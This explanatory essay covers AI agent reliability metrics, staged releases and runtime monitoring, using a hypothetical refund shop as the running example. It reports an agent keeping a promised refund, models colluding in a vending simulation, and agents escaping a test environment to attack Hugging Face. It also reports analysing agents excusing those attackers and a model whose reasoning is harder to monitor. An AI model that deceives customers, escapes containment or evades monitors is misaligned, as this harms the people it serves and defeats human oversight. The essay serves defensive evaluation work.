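*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

*Consistency* is the average of three scores. The first is outcome consistency. The second compares the actions in repeated runs of a task, both their mix (with the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and their order (by counting the steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another). The third measures how much costs vary, using

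exp(−standard deviation / mean)

averaged over resources such as money and time. If a refund run costs €0.21 on average with a standard deviation of €0.07, the score is about 0.72.

*Robustness* compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers calculate this score separately for faults, changed interfaces and reworded requests, then average the three.

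*Predictability* depends on whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The score is

1 − mean of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong refund at 90% confidence contributes an error of 0.81, and a correct one only 0.01. The researchers also report calibration (whether the agent is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80%) and discrimination (whether it is more confident in its correct results than in its wrong ones).

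*Safety* is

1 − share of runs that break a rule × average severity of those violations

GPT-4o reads the runs and judges the violations, which count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on severity.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare disasters barely change an average. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of the other dimensions and causes severe harm in 1% of runs, so its safety score is 0.99. Including safety would raise its overall score to 0.885, while a perfectly safe agent with the same other scores would get 0.8875. The researchers therefore treat safety as a condition an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores.

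### How the tests disturb the agent

In the fault test, software between the agent and its tools disrupts 20% of calls. Three-quarters of the faults are timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. The rest are mostly network failures, with a few truncated, garbled or empty results.

This disruption is milder than it sounds because, in the paper's pseudocode, the software that disrupts calls also retries them. It retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. The fault therefore reaches the agent in only about 10% of disrupted calls, or 2% of all calls. In a run of ten calls, the agent has about a one in five chance of seeing any fault.

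The researchers change the interface by renaming fields and altering formats, so that "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. The tool descriptions give the agent the new names. The shop's renamed delivery field was a different problem, because the lookup tool kept using the old name and returned an empty value. Testing the model alone would miss that, so the shop has to test the model and tools together.

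GPT-4o also writes five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One version is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Rewording can accidentally change the task. In an example from a stronger setting, which the main results don't use, a traveller's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total". An agent that books the wrong baggage after this change isn't necessarily fragile, so someone should read the rewordings before using them.

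### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on GAIA's 165 research questions and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk where agents change bookings and pay refunds. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word. Results still varied between runs, because small numerical differences on the servers can change which word is most likely.

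In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores averaged over both benchmarks range from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.82 | 1.00 |
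| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for handling faults, though this is less impressive because the test was mild. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

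Calibration has improved in recent models, but most still can't identify which of their answers are wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. The refund shop therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence to choose which payments a clerk reviews, unless its own tests show that confidence predicts which payments are wrong.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

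Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Results for three models show how much that conclusion depends on the measure. The τ-bench figures below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures come from its *Benchmark: GAIA* page.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
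|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench:** accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **GAIA:** accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Accuracy and reliability scales aren't comparable on a chart. Accuracy rises much more steeply, but Claude 3 Haiku already had a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, which left less room to improve. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score the newer model closed. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, that was 74% for accuracy and 63% for reliability on τ-bench, so reliability lagged slightly. On GAIA, it was 57% for accuracy and 32% for reliability.

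Outcome consistency can also fall as a model improves. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for consistency on GAIA because it failed nearly every task every time. A better model scores lower when it starts to solve some tasks only some of the time. An operator can avoid this misleading drop by taking only the tasks the agent has solved at least once and measuring how many of them it solves every time.

The predictability score has the opposite bias, because it tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always claims 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.84, and one that always claims 95% and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, although neither agent's confidence shows which of its answers are likely to be wrong. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's whole gain in reliability over Claude 3 Haiku comes from predictability, and the average of consistency and robustness barely changed.

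The consistency figures are also less precise than they look. The τ-bench scores in the table fit three runs per task (79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs), although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. Each gap between their consistency scores of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.76 therefore comes from a single task. With three runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.33 for consistency instead of zero.

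Princeton explains that an earlier version of the formula was too strict. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

Faults in benchmarks can also distort measurements of reliability. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. In an earlier Princeton test of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh), accuracy was 51.6% and reliability 0.76 on all 50 tasks, compared with 67.7% and 0.81 without the flawed ones. Predictability improved most, because confident correct answers were no longer marked wrong. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file on their own system or in online copies of the benchmark, and an agent that does this may appear both accurate and reliable.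 The Princeton researchers closed these gaps for the final version.

Princeton researchers say the newest models fit the same pattern, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.72, so the claim about GPT-5.5 can be true only if it is compared with the version of GPT-5.2 that used more reasoning.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee an agent will succeed every time, particularly on open-ended tasks. How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. Results from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, also can't show how reliable a model would be in another company's system.

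For a shop that pays refunds, the safety results are the most relevant, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 means that about five of 78 runs broke a rule. The violations' average severity was 0.6, so at least one must have been in the most severe category.

### Agents that fail late

Most of these runs end within minutes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine to test whether they can do simple work for much longer. Each subtask was easy, but performance often deteriorated over time.

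Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, in which the agent starts a business and runs it for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens of context. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

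Agents have improved but remain far below that. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. These three models competed with one another for customers, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

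Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though it was better aligned than earlier Claude models. Honest behavior can lower a model's balance. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, earned its $8,017 partly by promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on a second benchmark, so better conduct may not explain the whole drop.

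The final balance doesn't show when or why an agent failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes this criticism of final results in general. Averaging the balances loses even more information, because four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing have the same average as five runs that each end with $8,000.

To find late failures, an operator should count each month's failures as a share of the runs still working when the month began. If 10% of working runs fail every month, ten out of 100 fail in the first month and about four out of the remaining 39 in the tenth. The monthly risk hasn't changed, even though few runs survive the year. If eight of those 39 fail instead, something is building up, such as lost instructions or bad notes in memory. Five runs are far too few to tell these cases apart.

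The refund agent's runs are short, but its memory carries over from one run to the next. Before release, the shop can replay several months of old requests in order, with simulated payments and an initially empty memory, and compare the error rate in each month. That would give the notes about scratched toasters and worn pans time to accumulate.

### Breaking things on purpose

The benchmark *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents with repeated runs, altered tasks and infrastructure faults. The fault tests draw on chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. The shop can start testing in its sandbox.

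| Injected fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The order lookup times out once | Try again |
| The order lookup stays down | Hand the case to a clerk |
| The delivery date comes back empty | Hand over, without assuming the parcel was lost |
| The payment goes through, but the confirmation is lost | Check the payment record before paying again |

The shop should count a correct handover as a success here. The robustness ratio used by Rabanser and colleagues doesn't, because a τ-bench agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the expected final state. By that measure, an agent that guesses correctly when the database is down would look more robust than one that stops safely.

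Some weaknesses appear only in the live system, such as nobody reading the clerks' queue on Sundays. To find them, the shop can deliberately make one in 200 live order lookups fail, about ten a week, and track what happens to each customer. It should leave live payments alone, since a mistake there costs someone money. Staff also need a switch that ends the experiment immediately if a real outage begins.

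### Running the new version without letting it act

Old test cases may not resemble future requests. In a *shadow run*, the scaffold sends each live request to both the current version and the new one. The current version serves the customer. The new one can read orders and policies, but the scaffold intercepts its payments and messages, records them and returns a simulated confirmation.

This costs the shop about €420 a week in extra runs and puts more load on the order database. Clerks then compare the decisions. Suppose the new version disagrees with the current one on 6% of requests, or 120 a week. As in Kaplan's null test, the shop should also run a second copy of the current version. If the two copies differ on 2% of requests, about 40 of the 120 disagreements would probably have occurred without any change.

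Clerks need to read only the disagreements, which takes about six hours at three minutes each. The method misses cases where both versions make the same mistake. It also works poorly for conversations. If the new version asks for a photograph and the current one doesn't, the customer never sees the question, so nobody knows how the new version would have handled her answer.

### Release to a few customers

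When the new version starts to act, a *staged release*, also called a canary release, gives it a small share of customers first, then a larger one, and finally everyone. Suppose the shop starts with 5% of customers, who make about 100 requests a week. If the new version approves every request, it pays about 40 undeserved refunds in the first week, worth €1,600. With all the shop's customers, it would have paid €32,000. A separate daily cap of €500 for the new version, 5% of the shop's overall cap of €10,000, limits the loss further.

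A small release limits damage, but measuring quality with it takes a long time. A fault that affects 3% of requests has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the first 100, though staff still have to notice it. For a fault that affects one request in 1,000, the chance is under 10%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the shop needs about 290 requests to the new version, which takes three weeks. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 1,300 requests and 13 weeks. In both cases, clerks would also have to check the decision on every request.

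The shop can therefore use the first 5% to look for serious faults, then raise the share to 25% for a more precise comparison. At 500 requests a week, it needs about three weeks to detect the rise to 7%. The shop should decide beforehand which results will lead it to stop the release, because people can be tempted to explain away a bad number after weeks of work.

The scaffold should assign versions by customer, not by request. Otherwise a customer who writes twice about the same kettle may get two different answers, and a fault that appears only in a customer's second conversation will be harder to trace. Each version also needs its own memory. If the versions share a memory, the current one may copy the new one's mistakes, and both error rates will rise together.

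Even 13 weeks may be too short to reveal a fault that grows through memory. After the release, the shop can keep 5% of customers on the old version for a few more months, as long as the developer still offers the old model. If the approval rate then rises only in the new version, a bad batch of kettles can't be the reason.

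## Monitoring runs while they happen

Weekly tests and staged releases show how often the refund agent goes wrong. To stop a particular wrong refund, the shop needs a monitor that checks each run before the money is sent.

Different mistakes call for different monitors. If the agent tells a customer that it has refunded €93 when the payment was €39, ordinary code can find the mistake by comparing the two numbers. If it looks up the same order 15 times, a statistical monitor can flag the run as unusual, because a normal run has only one lookup. But if it treats a worn frying pan as damaged on arrival, the numbers and tool calls look normal, and the shop needs a second model to read the complaint.

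| | Fixed check | Statistical monitor | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Tool calls, results, final answer | Measurements of each step, such as the tool, the time taken and errors | The text of the trajectory, sometimes including the reasoning |
| Cost | Almost nothing | About a millisecond of computing per step | At least one model call per check |
| Delay | None, so it can run before an action | Often several steps, while evidence builds up | Seconds or minutes |
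| Blind spots | Mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for | Wrong content in a run that otherwise looks normal | False but plausible data, and misreadings it shares with the agent |

### Wink: correcting an agent during its run

Meta's Wink uses a model as the judge and then tries to correct the agent. Nanda and colleagues first read hundreds of sessions that programmers had marked "Dislike" to find out what had gone wrong. They then used a model to look for the same problems in about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use. The model found at least one problem in about 29% of those sessions.

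| Category | What the agent does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift: instructions not followed | Ignores a constraint or leaves out part of the request | 16.0% |
| Specification drift: unrequested changes | Edits things the user didn't ask it to touch | 6.6% |
| Reasoning problems | Repeats the same actions without progress | 5.2% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps sending invalid requests or ignores errors | 14.0% |

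The shares add up to more than 29% because one session can have several problems. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 and made fewer unrequested changes (5.2% of sessions instead of 6.6%), but it got into more loops. Tool call failures stayed at about 11%.

Wink corrects a run in four steps.

1. At a fixed interval, the scaffold sends the trajectory so far to an observer model. In one of the experiments, the interval was five steps. The agent keeps working and doesn't wait for the answer.
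2. The observer decides whether the trajectory shows one of the misbehaviours and, if so, writes advice.
3. After each action, the scaffold checks whether advice has arrived, and adds it to the record as a reminder that the user can't see.
4. The agent reads the reminder before it chooses its next step.

In one session, a programmer asked the agent for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began collecting and reading the code changes itself. It used the tool after receiving the reminder to do so.

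The observer runs asynchronously, so it never slows the agent down, but its advice can come late, sometimes after the agent has already recovered by itself. The observer also can't prevent an action, so the method suits work that people can undo, such as edits to code. The refund agent finishes in four steps, so an observer that runs every five steps would never check it.

### What Wink achieved

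Meta tested Wink for 15 days by switching it on for half of its live traffic and leaving it off for the other half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Times an engineer stepped in, per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The change in running time could be due to chance. The other effects are probably real but small, partly because the averages include all the sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct.

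The recovery rates look much more impressive. The agent recovered in about 91% of the 5,194 sessions with a single intervention. The rate was 79% in the 5,360 sessions with several interventions, and 74% for loops.

However, the 91% recovery rate relies on a model's classification of the 15 steps after the advice. When the researchers checked dozens of its verdicts by hand, they found a precision of about 86%. If that precision holds for all the sessions with one intervention, about 78% of them were correctly judged to have recovered, and the true rate is higher if the model missed any recoveries. A session counted as recovered if the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress, even if the finished code was wrong. There was also no comparison group, so the 91% includes any agents that would have recovered without advice.

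Another experiment does have a comparison group. In some sessions, the observer looked for misbehaviour but gave no advice, and 18.6% of its checks found a problem. When it also gave advice, 15.1% did, a reduction of almost a fifth. The published p-value is too small because it treats all the checks as independent, although each session had more than five. The difference would still be statistically significant even if checks of the same session had a correlation of 0.3. The larger concern is that the same observer gave the advice and measured its effect, so the result leaves out any problem the observer can't recognise.

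Nanda and colleagues also read a sample of the sessions where the agent didn't recover. In 37% of them, the agent had ignored the monitor's advice, and in 22% it had ended the task too early. More advice would hardly help an agent that ignores it, so a scaffold with this kind of monitor still needs hard limits on steps and spending.

### Three kinds of monitor in one study

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested fixed checks, statistical monitors and a model judge on 2,823 runs. The study deserves some caution because it has a single author, the agents used only three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Dubey injected most of the failures. Dubey also states in one place that 770 of the runs used real tools and in another that all of them did.

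His statistical monitor learns only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts the measurements of the next one, including the content of the text, the model's certainty about its words, the choice of tool and any errors. The surprise at a step is

surprise = largest value of ((predicted − actual) / usual error)²

taken over all the measurements. Suppose the monitor predicts that a reply will have 80 words and is usually wrong by about 20. A reply of 180 words then has a surprise of 25. A CUSUM adds up the surprises, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a level that only 5% of healthy runs reached.

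The monitor was good at detecting unusual behaviour. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, and 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five datasets. But when Dubey gave the agent a wrong document, the monitor caught at most 20% of cases, because an agent can work quite normally with the wrong document. Adding measurements of the tool results' content raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

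The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. On 1,882 runs that another research group collected, it caught under 5% of failures at a false-alarm target of 5%. Most of those failures (61%) ended within three steps of the first mistake. The refund agent's runs are about as short, so this type of monitor would probably miss most of its mistakes too.

### Moving the monitor to another model

Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. He measured its AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The transferred monitor's AUROC was 0.53, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

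The shop would therefore have to recalibrate such a monitor whenever the developer changes the model, yet it most needs a working monitor in the first days with a new model. The shop can collect the runs for recalibration beforehand by operating the new model in shadow, but clerks have to confirm that those runs are healthy. Otherwise the monitor would be calibrated to treat the new model's mistakes as normal behaviour.

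The monitor scored just as well without data on the model's certainty about its words. This is convenient for operators who rent their models, because many developers don't reveal that data.

### A judge and some simple checks

Dubey used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model judge. It caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases. With only 161 cases, the true detection rate could be between about 44% and 65%. The judge detected all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted data in the same set of runs.

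The fixed checks were much simpler. Each of the agent's tasks ended in a total, so one check recalculated that total from the tool results the agent had received. Another tested whether the agent had made every tool call the task required.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Check of the total and of required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
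| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

This comparison is biased in favour of the checks, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures from these same runs and because few real tasks end in a number that code can recalculate. But when he applied the unchanged checks to 120 new runs, they caught 54% of failures, or 93% when the check of required calls was included, and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They also worked on Llama without adjustment.

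Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, which could mean 46 false alarms a week in the shop. Fixed checks, like the other monitors, also cannot recognise a wrong but plausible number. If the order database gives the kettle's price as €93 instead of €39, the agent's answer will agree with the tool result. Only another source, such as the original payment, can reveal the error.

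Dubey also ran 30 tasks without injecting any failures, though with a setting that made the model's output more random. The agent failed in 11 of them. In seven, it stopped without an answer, and a five-line code check found all seven. The statistical monitor caught only one of the three cases where the agent invented a figure, and it ranked failed runs no better than chance. The monitor's results on injected failures may therefore overstate how well it would work in everyday use.

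### Going back and trying again

When a check found a mistake, Dubey's system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. He compared several kinds of hints on 55 failed runs.

| What the agent received | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only another attempt | 16% |
| A request to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general request to check its work | 36% |
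| The name of the failed check and the values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

With the best hint, the success rate over 120 tasks rose from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. The system fixed 25 failed runs and didn't break any correct ones, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct runs. Retrying without a hint would have raised the success rate to about 60%, so the hint accounts for a little over half of the gain.

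Agents that received the correct values did no better than agents that learned only which check had failed, but the differences between the hints are uncertain. Only the hint that named the failed check was significantly better than the plain retry after a correction for the five comparisons.

Retrying didn't help when the tool was broken, because the agent got the same broken result. In those cases the monitor was useful mainly for ending the run early. In one looping task, it stopped the agent after 10 steps instead of 30. The method also requires that the agent can safely return to an earlier step. Dubey's agents could do this because they gathered facts and calculated totals, but a refund agent can't once it has paid.

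A system that goes back also has to find where the run went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajAD* that general-purpose models struggled to recognise faulty runs and struggled even more to find the first wrong step. A small model trained on runs with planted errors did better. Without such a model, the scaffold can return to a fixed point, such as just after the order lookup, as long as the lookup was right.

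### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the largest published example of model-based monitoring, which covers the agents that OpenAI's own staff use for programming. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people for review.

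By March 2026 the system had run for five months and examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the monitor. No real session had reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored.

The alerts led to improvements. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, so it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

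These figures can't show how many cases the monitor missed. A thousand alerts could mean it caught nearly all the moderate cases or only a tenth of them. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but the incidents employees notice are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The absence of top-level alerts doesn't rule out severe cases either, since the monitor itself assigns the levels.

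OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure what share of cases its monitor misses. If people read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions out of 10 million and found no problem, as many as 10,000 sessions could still contain one. To measure how well a monitor catches rare misconduct, a company therefore has to plant known cases and count how many the monitor finds. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score in one such test, where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers the test easier than real use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since tested the company's internal monitoring as an attacker would, and thezvi sums up the outcome in *AI #192* as "more work left to do".

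The delay of up to 30 minutes also limits what the monitor can prevent. For the refund agent, a review that arrives half an hour later is too late to stop a payment that goes out at once, but it can stop one that the shop holds for 24 hours.

### Reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can expose a mistake before the agent acts on it. When the refund agent writes "food sticks to the pan, so it arrived damaged", a monitor can see the misreading, but the tool call alone looks like an ordinary refund. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers the reasoning the clearest sign that something has gone wrong, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*.

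A suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning is a good reason to look more closely. The other checks are still worth running when the reasoning looks harmless, because a model can leave out things that influence its actions.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can work out what the model is doing from its written reasoning. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the tests.

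OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning, Sify reports. Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. In the tests that caused most concern, researchers had instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. The results therefore don't show that Astra conceals anything in ordinary use, but they do mean that a monitor that depends on the model's reasoning may fail in the cases where an operator needs it most.

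OpenAI's researchers had expected something like this. In 2025, several of them co-wrote a paper that described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI still uses reasoning text for monitoring, and announced additional monitoring of Astra's reasoning.

Many operators never see the model's full reasoning, because developers hide it so that competitors can't train models on it. The shop should therefore test its monitor with the reasoning removed, and repeat the test when the model changes. The company Goodfire instead looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. These signs are harder to fake than text, but a shop that rents its model can't access them.

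### AI monitors or ordinary logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). The incident started a dispute about how far companies should rely on AI to monitor AI.

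Kahn concludes that companies should treat agents like employees who might turn against them, by restricting their access and watching the company network, which doesn't require knowing what they are thinking. Simon Willison, a widely read technology blogger, also prefers detailed logs that people can analyse with ordinary tools, because he fears that a malicious agent would try to deceive an AI monitor. He thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their agents' network traffic too loosely. Avery Pennarun, head of the network company Tailscale, adds that little of this is new to security specialists.

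The investigation of the attack supports some of their doubts. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. The investigators used $400,000 worth of model calls to analyse the material. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found the AI analysis often wrong, incomplete or overconfident.

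Some of the analysing agents also adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. One didn't clearly identify the use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that even the first agent's assessment was too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was a message board where the attacking agents had been making plans. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of the agents the investigators used had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe it deceived them, but they can't rule that out.

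On the other hand, three people couldn't have read the material in six days without AI. Hugging Face also used models to discover the attack. According to Vectra AI, a security company, the individual anomalies in Hugging Face's records looked like noise, and the attack became visible only when the system connected them. Models then helped to reconstruct the events from a log of 17,000 actions. The case supports Willison's demand for detailed logs and shows that models can be useful for reading them.

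Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing test environments, because agents will soon be better at finding the gaps. She proposes common standards for developers that would remove models' incentive to cheat in tests.

Kahn goes somewhat too far in taking the investigators' difficulties as a sign that monitoring an agent's reasoning may not work well. The investigators had to reconstruct what more than 1,200 agents had done together, whereas a monitor usually only has to decide whether a person should look at one run. But a judge that accepts the agents' own approval as an excuse would fail at that simpler task too.

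Separating the tasks resolves much of the dispute. The refund agent needs to connect only to the order database, the refund policy, the payment service and the mail server. A network log can reveal any other connection, and a firewall can block it, without a model. But refunding a worn pan produces the same network traffic as refunding a cracked kettle, so if the agent wrongly refunds the pan, only a person or a model can find the mistake. The shop should use a fixed rule wherever it can write one, and give the model judge the complaint and the policy instead of the agent's justification.

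### Combining monitors

Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, sells a monitor for coding agents called Watcher. A quick check examines each action before it happens and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can block them or refer them to a person. Apollo Research's *Watcher* explains that the monitor also scores longer parts of the session at intervals to catch problems that develop slowly.

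Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the system catches 93% of serious failures, raises false alarms on under 1% of harmless tool calls and adds 3 to 5% to the agent's costs. These are the maker's own figures. The false-alarm rate is per call, and a coding session may have 100 calls. At a rate of 0.5%, about 39% of harmless sessions of that length would have at least one false alarm.

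For the shop, suppose that 20 of the 2,000 weekly runs contain a wrong decision. A model judge catches 80% of the wrong runs it reads and flags 5% of the good ones. A cheaper statistical monitor also catches 80% but flags 10% of the good ones. Fixed checks catch half of the wrong runs and raise no false alarms. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, the shop can expect these results:

| Arrangement | Wrong runs caught | False alarms | Runs the judge reads |
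|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 16 | 99 | 2,000 |
| Statistical monitor, then judge | 13 | 10 | 214 |
| Fixed checks, then statistical monitor, then judge | 16 | 10 | 206 |

The last arrangement catches as many wrong runs as the judge alone, with about a tenth of the model calls and false alarms.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here because Dubey's judge and statistical monitor were good at detecting different kinds of failure. That is an advantage if either can alert a clerk. But the judge missed most cases of corrupted data, so if it had been required to confirm every alarm, it could have dismissed most of the statistical monitor's correct ones.

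Dubey's simulation shows how much the judge's quality matters. He first assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures. Calling it only for suspicious steps preserved 82% of the detections it would have made by reading every step, with 8% of the calls. When he used the detection rate he had measured for Gemini, 55%, the share of detections preserved fell to 43%.

The shop should therefore send alarms about things the judge is known to miss, such as an empty delivery date, directly to a clerk. It should also have the judge read a random sample of the runs that no other monitor flagged. Reading 100 such runs a week costs little and may reveal a kind of mistake that the shop's checks and statistics don't cover.

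The monitors also work at different points in the run. Fixed checks can run before the payment because they take almost no time. The statistical monitor can follow each step, and the judge can read suspicious cases while the payment is on hold. Someone has to receive the alarm before the hold ends, even at weekends. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

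## Detecting misuse by people

Monitors for malfunction look for mistakes by the agent. When a fraudster falsely reports a cracked lid, there is none to find.

The same steps can also be legitimate for one person and criminal for another. A security tester and a thief may both search a company's network for weak points, but only the tester has the company's permission. Sometimes one person does both kinds of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who broke into companies and claimed to have earned bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two of them. To detect misuse, a company therefore needs evidence about the person as well as the agent.

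### Four levels of detection

A company can look for that evidence in a single request, a whole session, everything one account does, or a group of accounts.

| Level | What it can show | What it misses | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An openly harmful demand | A harmless-looking part of a harmful plan | "Refund my neighbour's order to my card" |
| Session | A purpose that emerges over several requests | A plan spread over several sessions | A customer changes her story after each refusal |
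| Account | Repetition, unusual volume, a change of habits | Work divided among accounts, or a stolen account | A cracked lid every month |
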